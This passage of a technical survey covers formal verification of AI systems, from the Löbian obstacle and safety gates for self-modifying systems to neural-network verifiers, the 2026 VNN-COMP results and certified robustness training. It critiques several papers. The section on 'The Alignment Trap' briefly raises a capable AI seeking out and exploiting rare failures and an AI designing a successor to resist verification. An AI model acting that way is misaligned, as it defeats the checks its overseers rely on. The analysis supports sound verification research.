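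An agent that takes an action only after proving in S that the action is safe may want to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't foresee what the successor will do, so it tries to prove in S that every action S proves safe is safe. By Löb's theorem, S can prove this only if it already proves that every possible action is safe, including the disastrous ones. Unless its rule permits every action, the agent therefore cannot approve a successor that reasons as it does.

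Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this "Löbian obstacle" in 2013. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains their result as showing that each agent can prove the consistency of its successor's logic only if that logic is weaker than its own. The first agent could start with a hundred extra axioms, each stating that the system below it is consistent, but each successor would have one fewer.

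Limiting the length of proofs does not remove the obstacle, because Löb's theorem has a bounded version. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies that version to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. A program reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it finds a proof, within a set length limit, that the opponent will cooperate. The bounded theorem implies that two copies of this program will both find the proof and cooperate if the limit is large enough, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other, which looks like an endless regress.

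Several approaches partly avoid the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests reducing the successor to a theorem-proving assistant that takes no actions. The first agent can then check each proof before acting on it, so it doesn't need the general claim. For an agent that rewrites itself, the equivalent is to restrict which parts of its code it may change. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic instead. It shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow self-referring sentences, and presents two logics that avoid this.

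Other work uses probability or preference instead of proof. In a research description for the MATS training programme, Abram Demski proposes to model human science and AI progress as two logical inductors, procedures that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time. The aim is to find out when one should trust the other, which is still an open question. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport have proved that a certain idealised agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Their proof assumes that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, an assumption that *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to weaken. Even if that succeeds, an agent that does not prefer to modify itself is safe only if it was safe to begin with.

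Developers can avoid the obstacle more easily than in any of these ways, because it arises only when the case for the successor's safety depends on everything the successor proves being true. A proof that the surrounding software limits the successor to approved tools holds even if all the successor's reasoning is wrong. Developers can also verify an agent in a stronger formal system than the one the agent uses.

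### Systems that rewrite themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) models self-modification as a rule that takes a program and returns its next version. It proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next version will have the same safety status. The main condition is that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. The proof is sound and, as Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges, the result is Rice's theorem applied to the property of keeping the same safety status.

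Gumbau Mezquita then infers that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will still be safe after its next step. On this view, only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour, and so is no longer general, can have a lasting certificate. The inference is invalid, as the paper's example shows. A program in that example counts as safe if it answers every input, and the rule produces a next version that answers no input except possibly 0. The next version is therefore never safe, and an algorithm that always outputs "no" correctly predicts this. Only the current program's safety is undecidable here, and the inference assumes we already know it.

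A different example does give the result. Suppose the current program only prints a number k, and its next version runs the kth program in some list and then deletes the user's files. The current version is safe, but no algorithm can decide for every k whether the next one is, because that would solve the halting problem. As with fixed programs, though, a developer can refuse any rewrite that comes without a proof of safety, and the system can keep changing through rewrites that have one. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that restricting the permitted changes avoids the theorem but gives up some capacity for self-improvement. How much is lost depends on which useful changes have proofs, which the theorem doesn't address.

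The paper also considers having a second AI supervise the first, a third supervise the second, and so on. It argues that every such tower has an uncertified supervisor at the top. This conclusion depends on the theorem's assumption that every supervisor rewrites itself under a rule that can make it unsafe. The only reason given for the assumption is that a supervisor must be as expressive as the system it checks, or the system could misbehave where the supervisor doesn't check. Even if that were right, the supervisor would not have to rewrite itself. The reason also applies only to supervisors that judge a system by its behaviour on a limited set of inputs. The kernel of a proof assistant, for example, is a small, fixed program that can check proofs about programs far more complicated than itself.

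Gumbau Mezquita's argument about tests is stronger. If developers test each new version on inputs 0 to t and add one more input every time, a sequence of versions can pass every test and still fail on input t + 1 at every stage. Gumbau Mezquita also notes that a new version that starts work before its verification finishes runs uncertified until then. Making it wait avoids this, but the delay could be long.

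### A separate proof for each case

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* derives a limit on fixed verifiers using information theory rather than self-modification. It encodes a single interaction (an input, an output and a policy) as a string x. P(x) is the statement that the output complies with the policy, and K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. The theorem is that a sound formal system cannot prove the combined statement "P(x) and K(x) > n" for any x once n is large enough.

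If the system could prove that a particular string x has no description shorter than n bits, a short program could search through the system's proofs until it found one of such a statement, then print that x. The program would need a fixed amount of code plus about log n bits to specify n. For large n, this total is less than n bits, so the program would itself be a description of x shorter than n bits, and the proved statement would be false.

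This is essentially a theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, and it is correct. The paper concludes from it that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above a certain complexity. But the theorem only rules out proofs that K(x) > n, and a verifier can show that an interaction complies without proving that it is complex. Suppose a policy requires an output to contain an even number of digits, and the output is a million random digits. The string almost certainly has enormous complexity, which no ordinary formal system can prove, but a verifier can still certify compliance by counting the digits.

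The paper's remedy is to attach a separate proof of compliance to each case, which assumes that every compliant case has a proof. If the paper's conclusion were right, some compliant cases would have no proof in the verifier's system.

### Learned judgement and a geometric bound

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) presents a way to approve self-modifications with no risk. At each step, a system proposes a change to its parameters, and a gate accepts or rejects it. The gate's false acceptance rate, δ, is the probability that it accepts an unsafe change, and its true positive rate, TPR, is the probability that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens wants the sum of δ over infinitely many steps to be finite and the sum of TPR to be infinite.

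The first kind of gate is a classifier, which judges each change by a small set of measured features. Scrivens assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap, so that any set of feature values that safe changes can produce, unsafe changes can produce too. A gate with zero risk must then reject everything. For gates with some risk, a standard inequality gives

TPR ≤ C × δ^β

where C is a constant and β is between 0 and 1. If δ falls with the number of steps n as fast as 1/n², for example, and the overlap meets a further technical condition, the true positive rates have a finite sum. Scrivens notes that some more slowly falling risks escape this result, but also calculates a limit for any fixed number of steps. If the features of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves one standard deviation apart, and the false acceptance rates over a million steps add up to 1, the true positive rates add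 up to at most about 87. A risk-free gate that accepted half of all safe changes would reach 500,000.

The second kind of gate uses geometry. It starts from parameters that someone has verified as safe with a margin m, such as those of a robot controller that keeps the robot at least a distance m from every obstacle in a list of scenarios. Let L be a bound on how far the robot's path can shift per unit of change in the parameters. If the new parameters are less than m/L away from the original ones, the path shifts by less than m and the robot hits nothing in those scenarios. The gate accepts exactly the changes inside this ball, so its false acceptance rate is zero.

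The proof for the ball is correct, but the contrast with classifiers comes from the overlap assumption, which rules out any region that contains safe changes and no unsafe ones. The ball is such a region. The assumption doesn't constrain the ball gate because that gate uses the parameters themselves, while the classifiers use only features in which safe and unsafe changes look alike. A classifier that had the distance from the original parameters as a feature could learn the same rule. The information a gate receives and whether someone has proved a bound therefore matter more than whether the gate is a classifier.

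The ball also limits how far self-improvement can change the system. With a fixed centre, the system could accept 500,000 changes and still be within m/L of where it started. It can go further only after someone verifies a new centre and its margin.

Scrivens tested the method on GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, by training 147,456 added parameters. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below 32.6, twice its value after training. All 50 random changes inside the ball were safe, and 8 of the 100 outside it were unsafe. The gate accepted about 35% of safe changes.

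This is weaker than a guarantee, because Scrivens estimated L from random probes and multiplied by five for safety instead of proving a bound. The estimate of 0.168 gives a radius of about 97, but the experiment capped the radius at 2.53, half the size of the trained parameters. The success inside the ball is therefore weak evidence that the estimate is right. The eight failures occurred more than 1.5 times the capped radius from the centre, and any of them within 97 of the centre would refute the estimate.

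Scrivens also derived bounds on L mathematically. For GPT-2, these bounds allow only about 3.5 ordinary training steps before the model reaches the edge of the ball. The specification is also narrow, because a model can predict text well and still give dangerous advice.

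## How are neural networks verified, and how does the cost grow?

Scrivens could only estimate how far a change would shift GPT-2's behaviour. Neural network verifiers are programs that calculate and prove limits on such shifts, usually for changes to a network's input rather than to its parameters. A typical specification names a set of inputs and a condition that the output must meet on all of them. For an image classifier, the set might contain every picture that differs from a given photograph by at most one brightness step per pixel, and the condition might be that the label stays the same. There are too many such pictures to test individually, so the verifier has to analyse the whole set at once. Whether verification remains feasible for larger systems depends on how fast the computation this requires grows.

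### Limits for a network with two units

Take the network

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

where x can be any number from −1 to 1. The network computes how far x is from zero, so its true range is 0 to 1. Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 1.5.

Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, limits on the values a network can take for a whole set of inputs. The simplest version keeps one interval per unit. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification. The first unit reaches 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1, and the intervals don't capture that these can't happen together.

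Linear bounds keep that connection by expressing each unit's limits in terms of x. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends, and the same goes for ReLU(−x):

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2

ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

When we add the two, x cancels and leaves y ≤ 1. This proves the specification, and no tighter limit is possible.

The lower limit depends on the slopes we choose. Any line ax with a between 0 and 1 stays at or below ReLU(x), and any line −bx with b between 0 and 1 stays at or below ReLU(−x), so y ≥ (a − b)x. With a = 1 and b = 0 we learn only that y ≥ −1, but with a = b we get y ≥ 0, which is exact. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, adjusts such slopes step by step on a graphics processor to tighten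 the limits.

### Splitting into cases

Linear bounds are not always exact. Consider another network on the same range:

t = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − ½)

The network's output t rises from 0 at x = 0 to ½ at x = ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. The best linear bounds give only t ≤ ¾, so they cannot prove the specification t ≤ 0.6, even though it is true.

Splitting at x = 0 solves this. If x is negative, both units output zero and t = 0. If x is positive, the first unit outputs exactly x, so only the second needs an approximation, and the limit drops to ½.

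In a method called branch and bound, the verifier computes bounds, and if they don't settle the question, it picks an undecided unit, one whose input could be positive or negative, and treats the two possibilities as separate cases. It then repeats this in each case that remains open. Once a case has no undecided units, the network is linear in that case and an exact answer is easy to compute. Verifiers can also split the range of an input, which works well if there are only a few inputs.

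Splitting at x = 0 leaves y = x on one side and y = −x on the other, so no approximation remains. But n undecided units can require up to 2^n cases, so branch and bound is practical only when the bounds settle most cases early.

Another exact method, mixed-integer programming, describes each undecided unit with a switch s that must be 0 or 1. For r = ReLU(x) on our range, the conditions are

r ≥ 0, r ≥ x, r ≤ s, r ≤ x + 1 − s

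If s = 1, they force r = x, and if s = 0, they force r = 0. A general-purpose solver then searches over the switches. If we let s take any value between 0 and 1, the largest possible r is (x + 1)/2, the same line as before. So the two methods start from the same approximation and differ mainly in how they search. α,β-CROWN uses branch and bound for most networks and mixed-integer programming for some small ones.

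### Why the worst case is hard

Katz and colleagues showed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete by building logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them is a standard NP-complete problem.

To translate it, give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. For the clause above, use the unit

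ReLU(1 − (a + (1 − b) + c))

Each clause has a unit that, when the inputs are 0 or 1, outputs 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. The sum of these units is therefore 0 exactly when every clause is true. To rule out inputs strictly between 0 and 1, a second sum adds x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable x, which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. Some input makes both sums zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would solve every such puzzle fast.

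The construction needs only one hidden layer, so even a shallow network that isn't good at anything can be hard to verify. But not every network built this way is hard. VNN-COMP includes 100 random puzzles in this form, with up to 100 variables and five clauses per variable. Four verifiers solved all of them with a time limit of about 100 seconds per puzzle.

### Graph networks and transformers

Some networks accept inputs of any size, and verifying them can be undecidable. One example is a graph network, whose input is a graph: a set of points joined by lines, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. The network stores a list of numbers for each point and repeatedly updates it using the sum of the neighbouring points' lists. *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves that no algorithm can always tell whether some graph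 produces a given output if the graphs can be arbitrarily large and their labels are expressive enough.

They also prove that verification is decidable for networks that classify a single point, if the number of neighbours per point is limited. After k rounds of updates, a point depends only on points at most k steps away, so the limit means there are finitely many neighbourhood shapes to check.

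*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether any text makes a transformer output "accept". Many specifications reduce to this question. For example, to verify that a network accepts only texts in which a value follows every key, one checks whether it accepts any text that breaks this rule. The question is undecidable for a class of transformers that theorists commonly study. If the network's numbers have a fixed width, as on real computers, the question becomes decidable, but the worst-case time to answer it provably grows faster than any polynomial.

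*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) links this difficulty to the compactness that makes transformers powerful. It studies a simplified transformer with fixed precision, in which each attention step reads from a single position. A small transformer of this kind can count up to 2^(2^N), while a recurrent network, which reads text in order and keeps a running memory, may need to be exponentially larger to do the same. Because of this compactness, deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input at all can take memory exponential in the network's size.

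This is the clearest theoretical case in which greater expressive power makes verification harder, but the hard examples depend on extremely long texts. Even for N = 9, 2^(2^N) exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. Sälzer and colleagues show that if the text must fit in a window whose length counts towards the size of the problem, the question is only NP-complete, like the one for ReLU networks.

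These results don't establish how hard trained transformers are to verify. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes connecting the worst-case results to trained models as a central challenge. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) translates transformers into simpler machines that are easier to analyse, but acknowledges that this approach has not yet worked for practical language models.

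### The 2026 competition

The best evidence on how much computation verification takes in practice comes from VNN-COMP, an annual contest whose organisers run every verifier on the same questions, using equally priced hardware. In 2026, 13 verifiers competed. The main track had 3,373 questions in 24 benchmarks, with time limits from 20 seconds to about 20 minutes per question.

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of these questions, or 94%. It proved 1,982 specifications and found counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University wrote in two months with an AI coding tool, came close with 3,108. These totals are a little flattering, because 1,080 of the questions concern networks with only about 4,000 parameters. Without them, α,β-CROWN's share is 91%.

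The table gives its results on seven of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Time limit | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
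| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Tiny ImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The share of questions solved depends heavily on how people chose the questions. For the vision transformers, the α,β-CROWN team removed questions that a basic method could already prove and those for which an attack found a counterexample. The networks are also far from state of the art, with two or three layers, and label only about 60% of images correctly.

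Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer questions. These proofs are hard to confirm because the benchmark has almost no known counterexamples that would reveal a false one. The organisers marked ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Seven more of the 13 verifiers gave at least one such answer, and α,β-CROWN was among them with one. Anyone relying on a verifier's proof therefore also has to trust the verifier. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

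The 2025 contest was smaller, with 16 main benchmarks and seven ranked tools (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The vision transformers, VGG-16 and an object detector based on YOLO were on a secondary track that year. They joined the main track in 2026, where α,β-CROWN settled 66 of the 72 YOLO questions. The detector is a cut-down version that takes 52-by-52-pixel images. A benchmark enters the main track if at least half of the teams vote for it, so the move suggests that more teams felt ready to attempt these networks, but it doesn't measure how much the tools improved.

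### Useful proofs about collision avoidance

The ACAS Xu networks are the standard example of verification that proves something useful. They advise an aircraft whether and how to turn to avoid a collision. There are 45 networks, each with 300 units in six layers and five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for them in 2017. One is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

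The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers resolved all 186 combinations of network and property within the time limit of about two minutes. One of them, PyRAT, took less than three seconds on each of the first 46.

Having only five inputs greatly limits the possible combinations of on and off units. Without that limit, 300 units would have 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations. The 50 units in one layer can divide a five-dimensional space into at most about 2.4 million regions, so six layers allow at most about 10^38. That is still far too many to check one by one, but the bounds rule out almost all of them in large groups.

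The inputs are also physical quantities, so people could write down what the networks must never do. The proofs cover whole ranges of flight situations instead of small changes to recorded examples, but they concern only the advice given at a single moment. Proving that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision also requires a model of how both aircraft move.

### Parameters are a poor measure of cost

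α,β-CROWN settled every question about VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but left 77 open for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. This is because the exponential part of the running time comes from undecided units, not from parameters. If the input can change only slightly, most units stay on or stay off, so the network is almost linear and extra parameters mostly add more arithmetic.

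Some of the input changes tested in the benchmarks are very small. The VGG-16 questions range from changing a single pixel to changing the whole picture slightly. In MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 MetaRoom questions, but these cover little of what the robot will see when it crosses the room. The VGG-16 proofs also cover only 18 small neighbourhoods of inputs and do not establish how the network behaves on other pictures.

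The closest thing to a controlled measurement of growth comes from three pairs of image classifiers, each with a wider and a narrower version of the same design, that one of the organisers trained to be easier to verify. Ladner and colleagues report the share of 10,000 questions per network that α,β-CROWN failed to finish within 1,000 seconds. The failure rate was 6.6% for the narrower network and 14.3% for the wider one in one pair, and 2.4% and 4.0% in another. In the third pair, which faced larger changes to the image, the rate was 1.3% for both. Width can therefore raise the cost substantially, but three pairs are too few to establish a general rate of growth.

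### Rounding errors

Most verifiers model a network using exact real numbers, but computers round after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. Different processors may add the same numbers in different orders.

In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that the same input could produce different outputs on different hardware, and could violate a specification on one machine but not another. For 2026, the organisers fixed one reference version of the software. They also ruled that a counterexample cannot refute another tool's proof if it works only when a small error in the output is allowed. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because results very close to the limit can still depend on how a machine runs the network.

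A proof about the idealised network therefore doesn't strictly apply to the deployed one. This matters most when a specification leaves no margin. Rounding can't plausibly break y ≤ 1.5 for the two-unit network, but it could break y ≤ 1 if the arithmetic were less simple. A rigorous guarantee must bound the total rounding error on the hardware in use. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding on ordinary processors, but they don't claim this for graphics processors.

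### The distance to a frontier model

The leading companies do not publish the sizes of their models, but some openly released language models have about a trillion parameters. If frontier models are roughly that size, they are about 7,000 times as large as VGG-16 and 13 million times as large as the vision transformers that were so hard to verify with α,β-CROWN.

The difference in the kind of property matters more. Someone who deploys a language model wants to know what it will do with any prompt, including one written by an attacker, and over a long series of actions. A proof that the output stays the same when each number in the input changes slightly doesn't show this. A small change to a prompt, such as adding "not", can also reverse its meaning, and then the output should change.

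Of the competition's benchmarks, safeNLP is the closest to conversation. Its networks classify whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot, or whether a question is medical. A separate language model first converts each sentence to 30 numbers, which define a point. The benchmark uses the smallest box that contains the points for a set of generated rewordings of a sentence, and verifiers must try to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

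α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in 662. But each proof covers only a classifier with 4,000 parameters, and nobody verified the much larger model that produces the numbers. If that model places a new rewording outside the box, the proof doesn't apply. The box may also contain points that no sentence produces, so a counterexample need not correspond to anything a user could type.

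Faster verifiers would help with the difference in size but not with the missing specification. A few properties of text, such as the rule about keys and values, are easy to specify, and proving one of them for a large model would be real progress.

### Testing the "Alignment Trap"

*The Alignment Trap* makes a much stronger claim than the competition results support. It argues that as AI systems become more capable, verifying them takes exponentially more time, while society demands ever lower error rates because of the harm they could do. Its central theorem is that deciding whether a system is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. In a coNP-complete problem, every "no" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly, which here is a single unsafe input.

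The proof takes a logical formula with m variables and builds a system that is safe on exactly the inputs that make the formula true. The system is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for every input, and deciding that is coNP-complete. This is a valid worst-case result, similar to the one for ReLU networks.

The argument goes wrong when it is extended to small error rates. One unsafe input out of 2^m gives an error rate of 2^−m, so the theorem covers only required error rates below 2^−m. *The Alignment Trap* suggests that high-stakes uses need an error rate of at most one in a billion, and that verifying this is intractable for any sufficiently complex system. But 2^−m shrinks as m grows, so the theorem covers one in a billion only if m is 29 or less. A system with 29 input bits has about 537 million possible inputs, and a computer could test them all.

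For larger m, the theorem doesn't cover an error rate of one in a billion. About three billion random tests without a failure would support that rate with 95% confidence, as long as future inputs come from the same source. The number of tests needed doesn't grow with the system's capability.

Another theorem in the paper is that safe systems have measure zero among all possible parameter settings, so a randomly chosen system would have no chance of being safe. The proof assumes that an arbitrarily small change in the parameters can always push a safe system below the required margin. This is false for a system whose margin exceeds the requirement, because the margin changes continuously, as stated in the proof. In Agarwal's toy example, every threshold from 0.03 to 0.04 is safe, and a random threshold has a positive chance of falling in that range. In the paper's own simulation, 0.372% of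 50,000 random policies met the safety limit, but none should have if safe systems had measure zero.

The paper responds to the objection that it considers only worst cases by arguing that a capable system will seek out and exploit rare failures, and that one failure could be catastrophic. This is a good reason to want guarantees that hold for every input, but the complexity theorem is about the worst network, not the worst input. Every valid proof in VNN-COMP covers the worst input in its set, and α,β-CROWN alone found almost 2,000 such proofs, mostly for networks trained to do some task. Many of these networks were also trained to withstand small changes to the input, which can make verification easier, so the results may be worse for networks without such training.

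The paper's reply would be stronger if training tended to produce networks that are especially hard to verify, or if an AI system could design a successor to resist verification. The competition offers little evidence about whether training has this effect on large language models, because none of its benchmarks includes one. A successor designed to resist verification is a real concern, but a developer could refuse to deploy a successor that nobody can verify.

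## Do networks built to be verifiable perform worse?

Many networks in VNN-COMP were easier to verify because they had been trained to be. Researchers have measured how such training affects performance in most detail for image classification, where verifiable classifiers score lower than unrestricted ones. The gap ranges from a few percentage points to more than 40, depending on the method and on how large a change to the image the guarantee covers.

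Most of the figures come from two datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, and ImageNet has more than a million larger ones in 1,000 classes. Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test pictures that a classifier gets right. Certified accuracy is the share it provably gets right under every allowed small change. Calculating either requires the correct labels, which nobody has for new pictures, so in use the guarantee is only that no allowed change will alter the classification. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a network that is confidently wrong about a picture stays wrong under every change the guarantee covers.

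A picture is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, three per pixel. Some guarantees hold as long as no number changes by more than a set limit, usually 2/255 or 8/255, which is two or eight brightness steps. Others limit the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture by 2/255 gives a length of 0.43. ImageNet pictures have about 150,000 numbers, so a change of length 0.5 can shift one number by half its range or every number by about a third of a brightness step.

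### Training on the worst case

Certified training uses bound propagation during training as well as afterwards. For each training picture, it computes lower and upper limits on each class's score across all allowed changes to the picture. Suppose the picture shows a cat, and the limits are 2 to 5 for "cat" and 1 to 3 for "dog". In the worst case, "cat" scores 2 and "dog" scores 3, so training penalises the network even if the unchanged picture scores 4 for "cat" and 2 for "dog". Training then adjusts the parameters until the two ranges no longer overlap.

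The simplest interval bounds give the best results in training, even though they are loose and so exaggerate the danger. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites two explanations. The first is that tighter bounds make the quantity that training minimises less smooth and harder to optimise. The second is that interval bounds are fairly accurate on networks trained with them.

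The older alternative, adversarial training, trains on the most damaging change an attack can find. This underestimates the worst case, whereas intervals overestimate it, and the best current methods combine the two. Melis and colleagues first trained a "teacher" network adversarially, then trained a second network of the same design to match the teacher's answers on attacked pictures while penalising overlapping intervals. As they reduced the weight on the intervals, standard accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. The combined penalty is not a valid bound on the worst case, but the guarantee doesn't depend on it, because α,β-CROWN verifies the finished network separately.

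### Limiting how fast the scores can change

A network is 1-Lipschitz if its output never moves further than its input does. A chain of 1-Lipschitz layers is itself 1-Lipschitz, so a designer can enforce the limit one layer at a time. If the highest score exceeds the second highest by M, no input change smaller than M/√2 can alter the classification. Computing this certificate takes a single run of the network, whatever its size, and doesn't require splitting the problem into cases. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) used this approach to certify image classifiers with up to two billion parameters.

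The certificate is reliable only if the code that computes the limit is correct. One common method estimates a layer's Lipschitz constant from below, so stopping it early makes the certified distance too large. Brau and colleagues describe a formal verification project that found exploitable flaws in one widely used certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier approved 98.4% of a test set of handwritten digits, even though some attacks within the certified distance succeeded.

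### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier and needs no access to its internals. It makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and outputs the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability of the most common answer under this noise, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the winner stays the same for every change shorter than

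R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard bell-curve variable falls below with probability p. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The proof works because changing the picture only moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. Cohen and colleagues identify the classifier that, given the probabilities, would lose votes fastest as the cloud moves. With two classes, this classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the change, and even it keeps its majority up to distance R. Because that classifier loses its majority beyond R, nobody can prove a larger radius from the probabilities alone.

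In practice, researchers must estimate the probabilities from a sample, so the guarantee is statistical. They typically accept a 0.1% chance that the certificate for a given picture is wrong. In tests in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), certifying one CIFAR-10 picture using 10,000 noisy copies took 14 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

The noise also makes the picture harder to recognise. In the same tests, a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 had a standard accuracy of 86.6% but could certify nothing at length 1. Even a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies shows only that p_A is above about 99.93%, which limits the radius to 3.2σ, or 0.8. With σ = 0.5, standard accuracy fell to 73.5%, and certified accuracy at length 1 was 28.6%. Sun and colleagues partly avoid this tradeoff by using a second smoothed network to set the noise level for each picture. They prove that the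 guarantee still holds if the level stays constant throughout the certified region. Their system can certify some pictures at length 2.5, but its standard accuracy is only 70.5%.

Better denoising has helped more. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues passed each noisy copy through a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise, before classifying it. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues also trained the classifier on the noise that the diffusion model estimates worst.

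### The gap in figures

The table shows some of the best results. For comparison, the unrestricted classifiers that Carlini and colleagues started from scored 97.9% on CIFAR-10 and 88.6% on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Allowed change | Method | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per number | Certified training (Melis and colleagues) | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per number | 1-Lipschitz network (SortNet, 2022) | 54.8% | 40.4% |
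| CIFAR-10 | Length 0.14 | 1-Lipschitz network (Hu and colleagues) | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Length 0.5 | Smoothing (Carlini and colleagues) | 91.2% | 65.5% |
| ImageNet | Length 0.14 | 1-Lipschitz network (Hu and colleagues) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | Length 0.5 | Smoothing (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 79% | 74% |
| ImageNet | Length 1 | Smoothing (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 79% | 64% |

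Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet pictures, so their certified accuracy of 74% could be off by about nine points either way. Carlini and colleagues tested 1,000 and reported 71.1% at the same length. Their classifier's standard accuracy was 82.8%, about six points below that of the unrestricted classifier.

The gap on ImageNet has narrowed a lot. The first certified ImageNet classifier, PixelDP, had 33% standard accuracy and 16% certified accuracy at length 0.5. Cohen and colleagues raised these to 67% and 49% in 2019. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at 2/255 has risen from about 54% in 2018 to 65%. For 1-Lipschitz networks at length 0.14, it has risen from 61.4% in 2021 to 81.7%, partly because Hu and colleagues added computer-generated images to the training data.

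Progress has been weaker for larger changes. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz methods as the undisputed leaders on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the best result in the table is from 2022. Some reported gains also came from poor tuning of the older methods. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retuned several methods across the whole range between high standard and high certified accuracy. Most beat their published results, and recent advances were smaller than claimed, especially for larger changes.

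Rows of the table that measure changes differently can still be compared. On CIFAR-10, a change of up to 2/255 per number has a length of at most 0.43, so the smoothed classifier's 65.5% certified accuracy at length 0.5 also applies to all such changes. This matches the certified accuracy of Melis and colleagues, and the smoothed classifier's standard accuracy is 12 points higher. However, smoothing uses much larger networks and thousands of runs per picture, and it gives only a statistical guarantee. At 8/255 the length can reach 1.74, and smoothing certifies very little at that length.

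### Do accuracy and robustness conflict?

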